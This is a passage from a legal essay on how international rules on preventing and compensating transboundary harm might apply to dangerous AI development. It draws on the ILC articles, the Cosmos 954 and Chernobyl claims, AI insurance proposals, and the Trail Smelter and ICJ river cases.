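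Secrecy could undermine much of this. Under Article 14, a State may withhold information vital to its national security, as well as industrial secrets and intellectual property. A government could easily argue that this covers a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), its training methods and the details of its military uses. But the ILC meant the exception to be narrow. The State must still provide in good faith as much information as it can, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. If tests found that a model could attack infrastructure, the State would therefore have to tell other States, even if it withheld the method.

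Under Article 11, a worried State that has not been notified may request notification. It must give documented reasons, since the ILC wanted more than "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If the State of origin still thinks it has no duty to notify, it must document its own reasons and, if asked, enter into consultations promptly. During consultations it must, on request, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest the articles come to requiring a pause in AI development, but the State of origin could dispute that a suspension was appropriate, and any suspension would be temporary.

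Under Article 19, if the two States cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either may insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. Its findings would not be binding, but both States would have to consider them in good faith. This could help in a dispute over whether a model is dangerous, since much of the disagreement would be about facts.

### When a failure becomes a wrongful act

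In the sixth paragraph of its commentary on Article 1, the International Law Commission distinguished a prohibited activity from a State's failure to take precautions over it. The Commission wrote that the phrase "activities not prohibited by international law" was originally meant to separate liability from State responsibility. By 2001 the phrase also let affected States demand precautions without first settling whether the activity was lawful. A government can therefore ask for an assessment of a rival's training run without proving that the run is illegal or conceding that it is legal.

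The ILC added that if a State neglects its precautions, State responsibility could be engaged "to implement the obligations", that is, to have the State carry out its duties. Article 18 preserves all other obligations of States under treaties or custom. The ILC explained that if an activity appears to fall within the articles, no one should infer from this whether another rule exists.

So the 2001 text supports neither half of step 2. The ILC did not declare unprohibited activities lawful for all purposes, and the text contains no rules on compensation. Only a narrower claim remains, that a State's carelessness does not make AI development itself a prohibited activity. A State taking countermeasures on the basis of the articles could therefore demand the missing precautions, and perhaps the temporary suspension in Article 11, but not an end to the programme.

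The ILC wrote only that responsibility "could" be engaged, which leaves open when it arises. Coco and Dias write that a State breaches the no-harm principle only after harm has occurred and the State has failed to compensate for it. If that is right, countermeasures would be available only after a disaster that the State had left uncompensated. The conclusion of the four-step argument would then be nearly correct in practice, even though its second step was wrong.

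They support this view with articles about cyber operations. The view fits the older idea of liability better than it fits the 2001 text. It is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same chapter, where they describe the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment as an obligation to produce a specific result. A State breaches such an obligation by not carrying out the assessment, whether or not harm follows.

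The timing of a breach probably depends on the duty. The duty in Article 3 may be one that a State breaches only when the harm occurs. But a government that licenses a training run without any assessment, or before other States have had their six months to reply, has already failed to do what Articles 7 and 8 require.

The duty to notify may also help to identify the injured State. If an AI programme endangers all States more or less equally, it is hard to say which of them may take countermeasures. But the State of origin must notify each State likely to be affected, so any such State that received no warning could argue that the State of origin had broken an obligation owed to it individually, even if many other States could argue the same.

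### The legal force of the articles

All this assumes that the duties bind states. The ILC drafted the articles as a treaty, with a preamble that begins "The States Parties", but governments have never adopted them as one. The UN General Assembly has instead returned to the subject every three years. For its 2019 session, the Secretary-General compiled decisions by international courts and tribunals, a document listed in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

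In October 2022 the Assembly's legal committee debated the articles again, along with the 2006 principles on allocating loss. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* reports that delegates were split between developing a binding framework and keeping the texts as non-binding standards. The subject was due back in 2025 on the same cycle. Even if the Assembly had decided then to open negotiations, governments would have had to draft, sign and ratify a treaty before it could bind anyone.

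The duties therefore bind only to the extent that they are also customary law. The general duty of prevention is well established as custom, at least for the environment. The ILC relied on a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice described the duty as part of international law, and the Court confirmed in its 2025 climate opinion that it is customary. Coco and Dias argue that the duty was never only environmental, since its roots include older disputes about the use of weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. The ILC's definition of harm supports their argument, since it covers people and property as well as the environment.

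Legal opinion has recently moved towards stronger duties where no single country is the victim. In 2025 the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution titled *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, and defines risk much as the ILC did. It requires a State to have the risk assessed as soon as there are "plausible indications" of harm, and to notify all other States if the assessment shows a risk. These duties are owed to the international community as a whole, so any State may invoke responsibility for a breach.

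These rules would suit a danger like uncontrollable AI, but the resolution protects only the environment, and the Institute cannot make law. The resolution also leaves open whether a State that is not specially affected may take countermeasures, since it allows only action "in conformity with international law".

Customary law is much less likely to include the detailed procedures in the 2001 text, such as the six-month wait, the suspension during consultations and the compulsory fact-finding commission. These procedures would help a worried State most. A government that licensed a training run after five months without waiting for a reply would probably have departed only from a recommendation. One that licensed it without assessing the danger to other countries would be in a much weaker position, because international courts have recognised a duty to assess the risk of significant transboundary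 harm in environmental cases. Its best defence would be that the duty does not cover AI.

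## The 2006 Loss Allocation Principles, Cosmos 954 and Chernobyl

A government could take every precaution in the 2001 articles before licensing a training run, and the finished model might still damage another country's power grid. The ILC left open who should pay in such a case until 2006, when it adopted eight principles on allocating the loss (full text in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss*, 2006). If dangerous AI development is lawful but compensable, as in step 2 of the argument, rules like these ought to govern the compensation.

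In the preamble, the ILC recognised that accidents may happen even when the State of origin has complied with its duties of prevention, and it did not want the victims to bear the loss alone. It meant the principles as non-binding guidance for governments drafting laws and treaties.

### The eight principles

Under Principle 1, the scheme applies to transboundary damage from hazardous activities that international law does not prohibit. The ILC gave it the same scope as the 2001 articles, so the harm must again be physical. Principle 2 defines damage to include death, injury, loss of property, harm to the environment, and the reasonable cost of restoring the environment and responding to the accident. It defines the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity when the accident happens. The scheme's purposes, under Principle 3, are to compensate victims promptly and adequately and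 to protect the environment when damage occurs.

Principle 4 is the centre of the scheme. Under it, each State should:

1. take all necessary measures to make prompt and adequate compensation available to the victims of hazardous activities on its territory or under its control;
2. make the operator liable, or another person or entity where appropriate, without requiring proof of fault;
3. require the operator to hold insurance, bonds or other guarantees that cover claims;
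4. in appropriate cases, require the industry to set up a national fund;
5. ensure that additional money is available if the other measures fall short.

Suppose the chemical works on the border explodes and the people downstream lose $300 million. The company's insurance covers $100 million and an industry fund adds $120 million. The State should then ensure that the victims can obtain the remaining $80 million, but it need not pay this itself. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006, with commentary), the extra money could come from the national budget, from a pool to which operators contribute, or from a tax on the industry's customers. The Commission thought a tax might be particularly necessary where there are very few operators, and only a handful of companies train the largest AI models.

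The victims might not recover the full $300 million in any case. The ILC used "adequate" to mean less than "sufficient", so a negotiated lump sum can be adequate even if it covers only part of the loss, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate.

The ILC thought it unjust to make victims prove fault when the technology is highly complex and the industry keeps its workings secret. This reasoning applies to AI developers at least as well as to chemical companies. But victims would still have to show that the activity caused their loss, and the ILC admitted that courts treat causation unpredictably. Causation could be the hardest thing to prove after an AI accident, since investigators might have to trace the damage through several companies' systems back to one model.

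Strict liability regimes usually excuse an operator who took all appropriate measures if the damage was caused wholly by war, an exceptional natural event or someone else's intentional wrongdoing. The exception for wrongdoing could excuse a careful developer whose model a terrorist used to design a poison.

If the operator is the person in control at the time of the accident, an escaped model that nobody controls may have no operator. The ILC allowed States to make someone else liable, explaining that the aim is to reach the party with the most effective control of the risk or with the ability to pay. A State could therefore name the developer as the liable party in advance.

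Strict liability is often capped. The operator gives up the defence that it was careful and in return knows the most it can owe, which makes insurance easier to obtain. The ILC regarded this as a reasonable exchange but warned that a low cap could become a licence to pollute. Most regimes remove the cap if the operator was at fault.

Under Principle 5, if an accident causes or is likely to cause damage abroad, the State of origin is to notify the States at risk promptly and ensure an appropriate response. The States at risk are to take all feasible steps to limit the damage. If an AI model escaped, an early warning with a technical description would probably help other governments more than later compensation.

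Under Principle 6, foreign victims should have remedies in the State of origin that are as prompt and effective as those available to domestic victims, and access to the information they need for a claim. States should also try to conclude treaties on particular kinds of activity (Principle 7) and pass the necessary laws without discriminating by nationality or residence (Principle 8).

Governments discussed the text in the General Assembly's legal committee in 2006. According to the United Nations' *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2007), delegations welcomed many of its features, including the operator's strict liability, but disagreed about the State's share. Some wanted the State of origin to do more when the operator could not pay, or when the State had failed to prevent damage from an activity it had authorised. One suggestion was that when a hazardous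 industry moves from a rich country to a poor one, the company's home State should provide the extra money. Other delegations preferred the weaker obligation because they thought it reflected the lawfulness of the activities.

### Compensation and State responsibility

The delegations that linked the State's modest obligation to the lawfulness of the activity came close to step 2. The International Law Commission's own reason was narrower. In its commentary, it did not contemplate making the State of origin itself responsible for the damage because it assumed that the State had already performed all its duties of prevention. A government therefore cannot use the principles to show that it owes only compensation unless it first shows that it took the precautions the law requires, which is likely to be the point in dispute.

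The ILC also noted in the preamble that States are responsible when they breach their obligations of prevention. It explained that it wanted to keep claims over such breaches outside the principles, and that making the operator primarily liable "does not in any way absolve" the State of its own duties.

Suppose AI companies in two countries each lose control of a model, causing the same damage abroad. One government had assessed the project, inspected it and warned its neighbours, while the other had done none of this. Under the principles, the victims of both accidents should be able to claim against the companies. If the duty of prevention covers AI, the victims' government would also have a claim against the second State for its own failure. Full payment by the company would not settle that claim, because the second State would still have to start supervising its developers properly. If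 it refused, the victims' government might be able to take countermeasures.

The principles give an injured State much less to enforce. A refusal to pay is wrongful only if the State had an obligation to pay or to provide for payment. The ILC did not try to identify which principles reflected customary law, though it noted that some commentators regard the duty to ensure compensation as customary. Some delegations told the legal committee that the text was "innovative and aspirational" and did not describe existing law. So a State that does not require its AI developers to carry insurance, and has no fund for their accidents, has probably not broken any rule by that alone. Its neighbours could respond with retorsion, but probably not with countermeasures.

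### Cosmos 954

States have a binding rule on accidents caused by falling space objects. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a small nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit and broke up over northern Canada, scattering radioactive debris across a largely uninhabited part of the Northwest Territories. Canadian forces searched for the debris for weeks with American help. UPI (1981) put the cost of the search at more than $13.5 million.

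Canada and the Soviet Union were both parties to the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects. Under it, the launching State is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so Canada's claim did not depend on whether Soviet engineers had been careless. For damage to another State's satellite in orbit, the launching State is liable only if it was at fault. Unlike people on the ground, countries that put satellites into orbit have accepted the risks of spaceflight.

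The Convention also covers private launches. If a company's rocket takes off from a State's territory and falls on a foreign town, the State itself owes compensation. No comparable rule exists for a company's chemical works or data centre.

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the Convention's time limit of one year from the crash expired. It asked for C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as the wages of government employees. The debris had injured no one, and the Convention defines damage as death, injury to health, or loss of or damage to property. Canada therefore argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use.

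Canada relied on customary international law as well as the Convention. *After the Fall* (1982) recounts that Canada alleged, in paragraph 21 of its claim, that the mere fact of the satellite's trespass violated Canadian sovereignty. A violation of sovereignty is a wrongful act, so Canada was asking for the same money on two grounds, only one of which required a wrong. It could do this without arguing that satellites with nuclear reactors were illegal.

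Canada's allegation that the satellite violated its sovereignty is awkward for the argument against countermeasures. The Liability Convention is the closest thing in international law to a rule that a State may carry on a dangerous activity and pay for the damage, yet Canada alleged a wrong as well. But no tribunal ruled on the allegation, and the theory behind it is doubtful because nobody steered the satellite into Canada. If every accidental intrusion violated sovereignty, so would every chemical spill that crossed a border, and a separate law of liability would serve little purpose.

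The two governments reached a tentative agreement in November 1980, after three rounds of talks, and signed it in Moscow on 2 April 1981 (Government of Canada, 1981). The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in final settlement of all matters connected with the satellite's disintegration, including the sovereignty claim. This was about half of what Canada had claimed and less than a quarter of what the search had cost. The agreement contains no admission of liability and does not mention the Convention.

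Canada might not have done much better by holding out. If negotiations fail, either State can have a claims commission set up under the Convention, but the commission's decision is binding only if both States have agreed to that. The Convention contains the strictest liability rule that States have accepted for themselves. According to Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention (1972)*, States have formally invoked the Convention only once, for this claim, which settled for half the amount Canada sought.

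After it was paid, Canada pressed for safety rules at the United Nations. In 1992 the General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power sources in space, under which a launching State should assess the reactor's safety before launch and warn other States if the reactor is likely to fall back to earth.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Other governments banned the sale of contaminated food, restricted the movement of livestock and compensated their own farmers. Some reserved the right to claim against the Soviet Union, but no State brought a claim.

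The two treaties on nuclear accidents offered little help. The Paris Convention of 1960 was mainly for Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 was open to the whole world. Both made the operator of a reactor liable without fault and generally required victims to sue in the courts of the country where the accident happened, but the Soviet Union had joined neither.

Membership would not have helped the victims much. The Vienna Convention let states cap an operator's liability at as little as $5 million in 1963 values, and its definition of nuclear damage did not clearly include the cost of precautions, such as throwing away milk on government orders. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the Paris and Vienna conventions also operated independently until the late 1980s, so an accident in a Paris country did not automatically create liability for damage in a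 Vienna country.

That left customary law, where a claimant could have argued that a State is strictly liable for harm from exceptionally dangerous activities. But States had written that rule down only for space objects, and for reactors they had chosen to make the operator liable. A claimant could also have alleged that the Soviet Union failed in its duty of care, through the reactor's design, its operation on the night of the accident or the late warning. This claim seems respectable, especially regarding the warning. But the Soviet government held most of the evidence and did not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

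Political motives are harder to establish, but several countries that received fallout ran reactors themselves and may not have wanted a precedent that could later apply to them. Western governments probably also cared more about Soviet cooperation on reactor safety than about money that Moscow would have struggled to pay. The absence of claims therefore does not show that other governments thought the Soviet Union had behaved lawfully, though it does show that victims had little assurance of compensation where no treaty applied.

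The first reforms came in September 1986, five months after the explosion, when States adopted a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. A joint protocol of 1988 linked the Paris and Vienna conventions, so that victims in a State that had joined one could benefit from the other. In 1994 States adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations.

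The rules on compensation took longer to change. In 1997 members of the Vienna Convention agreed to raise the operator's minimum liability to 300 million special drawing rights (an IMF reserve unit worth somewhat more than a dollar), part of which the State may provide. They also widened the definition of damage to include lost income, environmental restoration and preventive measures. A separate convention of the same year provides for a supplementary international fund.

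The Paris Convention now provides three layers of compensation, which Tran puts at a minimum of €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the State where the reactor stands and €300 million from the member States together, for a total of €1.5 billion. Belarus, which was part of the Soviet Union in 1986, later estimated its losses from Chernobyl over thirty years at about $235 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

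During these negotiations, governments also discussed making States themselves liable for nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt the idea. The Soviet Union had owned and run the reactor, warned its neighbours late and contaminated much of Europe. Its neighbours still would not accept State liability for their own reactors, although States were already liable for damage caused by their satellites.

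### Who pays under the existing treaties

After reviewing the existing treaties, the International Law Commission found that States had accepted direct liability "essentially" only for activities in outer space, although the phrase "lawful but compensable" suggests that a State may do something dangerous as long as it pays for the damage. For other activities, States have made the operator pay, usually up to a limit. In 2011 an international tribunal declined to hold States strictly liable for damage caused by the deep-sea mining companies they sponsor.

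| Activity | Who pays first | Limit | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space objects that cause damage on the ground (1972) | Launching State | None | Nothing further |
| Oil tankers (1992 rules, with the limits of 2003) | Shipowner | About 90 million special drawing rights | International fund, up to 203 million in total |
| Nuclear reactors (Paris Convention as revised in 2004) | Operator | At least €700 million | The reactor's home State, then all member States |
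| Other hazardous activities (2006 principles, not binding) | Operator | Left to each State | Industry fund, then extra money that the State should arrange |

Where no treaty applies, the loss stays with the victims unless their own government helps them, as happened to the farmers after Chernobyl. No treaty currently makes a State or a developer strictly liable for damage that an AI training run causes abroad, so foreign victims would have to sue under national law. Tran notes that even recent reforms, such as the European Union's revised rules on defective products, mostly apply only within national or regional borders.

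A government that defends its AI programme as "compensable" should therefore expect questions about who would pay, how much and under what rule, and at the moment it would have no good answers.

### Proposals to make AI developers pay

Most proposals for filling this gap borrow from nuclear power. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers were wary too. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Tran, the act required operators to buy between $50 million and $65 million of private insurance, and the federal government indemnified them for damage above that. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a similar framework for AI because insurers find its harms hard to price.

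*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the most detailed use of the precedent. It proposes a special regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Only the model's developer would be liable, regardless of fault. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

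Trout defends the limit on liability because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. Lawmakers can therefore improve matters by setting the limit well above the developer's assets and requiring insurance. He doubts that a limit much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would do less instead. His support for a high limit fits the ILC's advice. But the developer's fault should matter too, since otherwise a reckless company would owe no more than a careful one.

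In Trout's scheme, insurance also makes developers pay for risks they underestimate, and the companies that race ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of damage, but its developer believes the chance is one in ten thousand. The developer would count the risk as a $20 million cost. An insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge at least $2 billion, which the developer would have to pay before the run.

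Trout also expects insurers to act as regulators. No single insurer could cover so large a risk, so insurers would have to form a pool. The pool would have good reason to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. American nuclear insurers already inspect power stations. When a utility's chief executive once ignored warnings, the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, shared them with the company's board and the government regulator, which led to his dismissal.

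Whether insurers would behave this way for AI is uncertain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that if a law requires AI companies to insure but lets insurers exclude catastrophic risks, insurers are almost certain to exclude them. The law would then cover many small accidents but not the large ones. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) reported that some insurers were already excluding AI risks from their policies. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, though he says he finished the research before he joined it. His proposal meets this objection only if the law names the catastrophic risks and requires insurers to cover them.

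The nuclear comparison is weaker across borders. Tran sees promise in strict liability, compensation funds and international risk sharing, but notes that governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and that poorer countries might be unable to meet insurance requirements on the scale of the Paris Convention's. A reactor stands in one place and has one operator with substantial capital, whereas a small company in Southeast Asia may build a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download. The small company may be unable to pay if it alone is liable, while holding only the American developer liable would make it responsible for uses it never saw. When States were drafting the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria raised a related complaint that sending every claim to the operator lets other negligent parties escape liability.

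Public money is also controversial. Tran describes the no-fault schemes that international bodies set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines, which paid victims quickly, even in countries with weak courts. Governments could justify these schemes because vaccination protects everyone. But AI developers are mostly private, for-profit companies, and a State that covers their accidents may leave taxpayers with the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Tran also doubts that the United States and China would easily negotiate a common fund while each suspects the other of hiding risks, and does not propose a specific institution.

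### Losses that nobody can repay

The prospect of paying compensation influences a developer only up to the amount it can lose. If a company has $500 billion in assets and a training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can pay at most $500 billion, so its expected payment is only $5 billion. If its liability were capped at $200 billion, the expected payment would fall to $2 billion. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof, and the unpaid share grows with the size of the accident.

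Governments can cover damages that companies cannot pay, as in the nuclear treaties, but they can be judgment-proof too. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, accepts that after an existential catastrophe nobody could hold the developer, its insurer or its government to account. He therefore proposes charging developers in advance. Any company training a model above a certain size would pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run. The nuclear industry paid similar fees for government cover, but the government based them on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the reactor more safely.

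To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers. Each expert would give an estimate and predict the others' answers. The government would pay most for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest earns most by being honest too. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could leave out a company's own answers when setting that company's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

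The method can draw out what experts believe, but it cannot ensure that they are right about a kind of disaster that has never happened. Trout says that it needs more testing. The scheme is also designed for one country. A government that set the fee would have to count damage to foreigners as heavily as damage to its own people, and it has little reason to do so unless a treaty requires it. A State worried about a rival's AI development gains nothing from the scheme if the rival does not charge the fee.

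More fundamentally, the fee is a tax on risk, and none of it goes to victims. Trout's proposal implies that compensation cannot deal with the worst cases. Compensation works only if someone is left to claim it and someone is left to pay. The Soviet Union broke up five years after Chernobyl, and Ukraine and Belarus, whose people had suffered much of the worst damage, inherited a large part of the cost. An unstoppable AI system that spread across the world might ruin the State of origin along with its neighbours, and after human extinction there would be no claimant.

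The ILC tolerated hazardous activities partly because they are useful, and in return it insisted that innocent victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. If an AI programme could cause a loss that nobody could compensate, the State of origin can offer its neighbours only the programme's usefulness. The lack of a compensation fund does not make the programme unlawful. But the government cannot answer its neighbours' fears by promising to pay, and anything they can lawfully demand of it must be based on the rules on prevention.

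## Trail Smelter and the river cases

Tribunals have several times applied the rules on prevention to projects that were legal in the country where they took place. Four of these disputes concerned a metal smelter, a pulp mill, a dredging programme and a border road. No tribunal found the project itself unlawful, but the governments that allowed the mill and built the road had committed wrongful acts in how they did so. Step 3 of the argument requires a wrongful act.

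### The smelter at Trail

A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, in the Columbia River valley about seven miles from the American border. In 1925 and 1927 it built two chimneys 409 feet high and greatly increased its output, and by 1930 the plant was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. The wind carried the fumes down the valley into Washington State, where they damaged crops and trees.

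At first the company paid individual farmers. Then in 1928 the farmers set up an association whose members could not settle without its approval, and the two governments took over the dispute. A joint commission assessed the damage through the end of 1931 at $350,000. Canada wanted to adopt the report, but the United States was dissatisfied because the fumes were still doing harm.

In 1935 the two governments signed a convention. Canada promised to pay the $350,000, to let a tribunal of three decide what was due for later damage, and to ensure that the tribunal's decision took effect. The tribunal would also decide whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, and how it should operate. It made its first award in 1938 and its final award in 1941. Both awards appear in *Trail smelter case* (1952), in the United Nations' Reports of International Arbitral Awards (UNRIAA).

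Because of these promises, the tribunal did not need to consider whether general international law obliged Canada to pay for past damage. It noted that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for that damage.

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest, and received $78,000 for the damage between 1932 and October 1937. The award included $16,000 for timberland, and the rest was for farms and other land. The tribunal rejected the claim for local shops that had lost trade because their customers were poorer, since it thought this loss too indirect. It also refused to pay for the American government's investigations, which the United States had presented as damages for a violation of its sovereignty. The tribunal did not decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty. Canada later made the same kind of claim over Cosmos 954.

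The arbitrators thought they knew too little about the valley's weather to write permanent rules for the smelter in 1938. They appointed two scientists to supervise the plant for a trial period, and the scientists' team tracked the smoke with balloons and aircraft. The 1941 award then set hourly limits on sulphur that varied with the season, the wind and air turbulence. In the growing season, if a recorder between Trail and the border showed too much sulphur dioxide for forty minutes while the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions, or stop them if the air was too still to disperse the smoke. Investigators from either government could inspect the plant. After 1942 a panel of scientists could change the rules, and its decisions would bind both governments.

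The tribunal also protected the smelter's business. It rejected an American proposal that the smelter pay a fixed sum whenever readings passed a certain level, because this would hamper the plant unnecessarily. When the scientists noticed that interpreting the limits literally would often shut down the whole smelter, the tribunal confirmed their narrower interpretation.

An equivalent for AI would let scientists whom both governments trust inspect a developer's data centres and halt a training run when test results exceeded an agreed threshold. But the Trail Smelter tribunal could impose its rules on a private company only because Canada had agreed in advance to accept them.

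### Why both camps cite the award

In the case's best-known sentence, from the 1941 award, the tribunal said that a State may not use its territory, and has no right to "permit the use" of it by others, in a way that causes fumes to injure another State's territory, property or people, when the case is serious and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It then held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter".

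The case can be read as an example of liability for a lawful business, since smelting was legal, the plant stayed open and Canada paid. The tribunal also ordered an indemnity for any future damage, whether or not the smelter had followed the new rules, so this liability did not depend on fault. The two governments would first have to agree on how to handle the claims. An encyclopedia entry, *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, calls the case the first decision to recognise international liability for damage to another nation even without a treaty obligation to prevent it.

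Those who see a breach of duty in the award rely on its wording, because saying that a State has no right to permit something amounts to prohibiting it. In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission likewise cited the award as support for the principle of prevention. The tribunal had also relied on an American case in which Georgia sued copper smelters in Tennessee over their fumes. In that case, the Supreme Court wrote that one should not lightly presume that a state would "give up quasi-sovereign rights for pay", and that the state could insist that the infringement stop. This contradicts the idea that a polluter may continue polluting as long as it compensates its neighbours.

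Much of the disagreement comes from treating the two awards as one. The tribunal awarded the $78,000 in 1938 under the convention, so the payment does not show that States must pay for harm from lawful businesses when they have not agreed to. The tribunal wrote the sentence on fumes three years later, in answer to the question about future damage, and was describing a duty that Canada already had under general international law. Reading the case as one about breach is therefore more convincing, although the tribunal never declared that Canada had broken this duty in the past.

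The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's "conduct", which goes further than the ILC's later rules, since those do not attribute a private company's acts to the State. But the tribunal explained that Canada had to ensure that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's own obligations. Canada could permit smelting, but not smelting that caused serious injury in Washington.

A government worried about a rival's AI has no injury to prove yet. One of the precedents the tribunal discussed is closer to its position. The Swiss canton of Soleure sued the canton of Argovia over a shooting range that endangered people on Soleure's side of the boundary, and the federal court stopped the shooting. When Argovia planned safety improvements, Soleure objected that some danger would remain, but the court let the shooting resume because it thought demanding no danger at all went too far. The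 court thus halted a permitted activity because of risk alone, until Argovia had made it reasonably safe. But both cantons were subject to the same court, which is rarely true of two rival States.

### Two pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty requires each country to inform a joint river commission before carrying out works that might significantly harm the river. Between 2003 and 2005, Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river's bank. According to Maljean-Dubois and Richard, the Spanish backers of one mill abandoned it in September 2006. The other mill began production in November 2007. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes it as one of the largest in the world.

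Argentina sued in 2006 and asked the International Court of Justice to suspend construction while the case went on. The Court refused by fourteen votes to one because Argentina had not shown that the works posed an imminent threat of irreparable damage. A government that asked the Court to halt a foreign training run would face the same test.

In its judgment of April 2010, the Court distinguished procedural obligations from substantive ones. Procedural obligations are the steps a State must take around a project, such as assessing it, notifying the neighbour and negotiating. Substantive obligations concern the result, in this case protecting the river from pollution. Argentina argued that breaching the procedural obligations automatically meant breaching the substantive ones. The Court agreed that the two were linked, since the procedures exist to prevent harm, but held that a State answers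 for each separately.

Uruguay lost on procedure. According to the International Court of Justice's page on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, Uruguay issued the first environmental authorisations for both mills and a port terminal before it informed the river commission, and let building work begin while the two countries were still negotiating. But the Court held that Uruguay's wrongful conduct ended in February 2006, when the negotiating period ran out. After that, Uruguay could build at its own risk, even though Argentina still objected.

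Argentina lost its substantive claims. Among other things, it blamed the working mill for an algal bloom in February 2009, but could not prove the link. The Court refused to make Uruguay prove that the mill was safe. Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, objected that the Court had weighed complicated scientific evidence without appointing its own experts.

Argentina wanted the mill dismantled. The Court considered this an inappropriate remedy for a procedural breach. It declared that Uruguay had acted wrongfully, treated the declaration as sufficient satisfaction, and allowed the mill to keep running.

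The judgment was still valuable to later claimants because the Court held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. Until then, States had usually accepted this duty by treaty. The duty to notify came from the 1975 treaty and bound only its two parties.

### Dredging, a road and three channels

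The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica owns the southern bank along its lower course. In 2010 Nicaragua began to dredge the river. It also sent soldiers into a small disputed wetland near the mouth and dug a channel there. Costa Rica sued. Nicaragua then sued over a road of about 160 kilometres that Costa Rica had begun building, much of it within 100 metres of the river. The Court decided both cases on 16 December 2015.

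The Court first set out the steps a State must take. Before starting a project, the State must find out whether it risks significant harm to another State. If it does, the State must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the State must notify the neighbour and, where necessary, consult it.

Under this test, Nicaragua did not need a full assessment of its dredging, because the Court saw no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica. Costa Rica also did not prove that the dredging had caused harm.

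According to the International Court of Justice's press release on *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), Costa Rica violated its duty to assess the road's impact but did not breach its substantive environmental obligations. The Court found that the road had carried a risk of significant harm because of its length, its closeness to the river and the protected wetlands downstream, yet Costa Rica studied its effects only after work had started. Nicaragua complained that soil washed off the road into the river, but this soil made up at most about 2 per cent of the river's sediment, and Nicaragua could not show that it did significant harm.

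Costa Rica had argued that the road was an emergency measure, because Nicaraguan troops were occupying its land and it needed access to the border. The Court found that there had been no emergency, since the road would take years to build and little of it ran near the occupied area. It therefore did not decide whether an emergency can excuse a State from the assessment. If a government skipped an AI assessment because a rival was ahead, a court could likewise expect it to show that the emergency was real and that the unassessed project could help with it.

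The Court declined to ask whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua, because that duty depended on an assessment that Costa Rica had never made. This result is awkward because a State that never looks for a risk breaches a different duty from one that finds a risk and hides it. As in Pulp Mills, the Court thought its declaration was a sufficient remedy. It refused to order Costa Rica to restore the riverbank, but added that Costa Rica would have to assess any further risky work there.

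The wetland belonged to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua had violated Costa Rican sovereignty by digging channels there and stationing troops. Nicaragua had also dug two more channels in 2013, in breach of a Court order. Costa Rica did not have to show that Nicaragua had been careless, because a State may not dig on its neighbour's land, however carefully it does so.

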